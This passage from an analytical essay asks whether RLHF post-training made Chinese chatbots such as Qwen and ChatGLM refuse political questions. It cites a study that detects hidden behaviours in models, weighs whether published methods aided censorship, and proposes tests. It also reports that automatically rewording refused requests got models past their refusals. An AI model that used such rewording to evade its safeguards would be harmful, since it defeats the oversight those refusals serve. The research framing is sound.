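An experiment on Qwen2.5 comes closer to isolating the training stage responsible. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) adjusted the base model so that its internal activity matched that of the instruction-following version on harmless text. Their activity then matched on other subjects too, but still differed sharply on prompts about sensitive Chinese politics. The same procedure produced no such gap between the two versions of Llama 2. This is good evidence that post-training changed how Qwen2.5 processes these subjects, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference learning.

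The models in the newest tests also came out up to three years after the 2023 papers, so Qwen3.8 Max's refusals can't show how Alibaba labelled preferences for the first Qwen.

### Did publishing the methods help censorship?

American researchers, and later Fudan, arguably made it cheaper to build chatbots that comply with Chinese rules. Askell and colleagues had warned about this misuse, and RLHF needs no changes to allow it. If annotators prefer a refusal to a frank answer in 95% of pairs about some event, the standard loss trains the reward model towards scoring the refusal about 2.9 points higher, and PPO then makes refusals more common.

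RLHF could also let companies comply with less harm to the product. Zhipu's filter blocked a harmless question about a clothing company. A model trained on enough comparisons might answer that question and decline only the ones regulators care about. Fudan's English model handled harmful requests much better after PPO than after SFT alone, so RLHF may teach a model something that example answers don't. Fudan made the method easier to try by releasing its code and a Chinese reward model.

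The opposing reading is that the methods carry no particular values and that companies had other ways to comply with political rules. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, refused none of Pan and Xu's questions. ChatGLM's makers said in March 2023 that they had used RLHF, yet the early version in the study refused only 10%. A company could write SFT examples that decline political questions, remove documents from its pre-training text, or block keywords. It would probably need a filter anyway, because rewording a request can get past a model's refusal. When Liu and colleagues automatically reworded the English requests that the Chinese models had first refused, the models complied with 74.5% of them.

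Both readings can be partly right, since a method with no built-in values can still make someone else's rules easier to enforce. They differ on how much harder compliance would have been without it, and there is little evidence that the effect was large. The clearest case of enforcement at any of these companies is Zhipu's filter, which doesn't depend on RLHF. Publishing the method more plausibly helped the companies build useful chatbots, which they then had to make compliant by any means that worked.

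Four kinds of evidence would help decide:

1. The companies' annotation guidelines and a sample of their political preference pairs would show whether annotators rewarded refusals or official accounts.
2. Pan and Xu's 145 questions, put to the base, SFT and PPO versions of one model with no filter, would show where refusals increase. Zhipu trained SFT, DPO and PPO versions of the same models, so it could run most of this test. A jump between SFT and PPO would point to RLHF, while equal rates would count against it.
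3. The same questions, put to the finished model with its filter on and off, would measure the filter's share.
4. Company records from 2023 would show what it took to pass the security assessment, and whether engineers had tried SFT and filters first.

Outside researchers could start by testing Fudan's public Chinese reward model. They could have it score a factual answer to a question about Tiananmen and a refusal to answer it, then do the same for a protest in another country. If the refusal scored higher only for Tiananmen, there were probably political preferences in Fudan's labels or in the model Fudan started from. Scoring the same answers with a reward model trained from the same starting model on non-political labels would help show which was the source.
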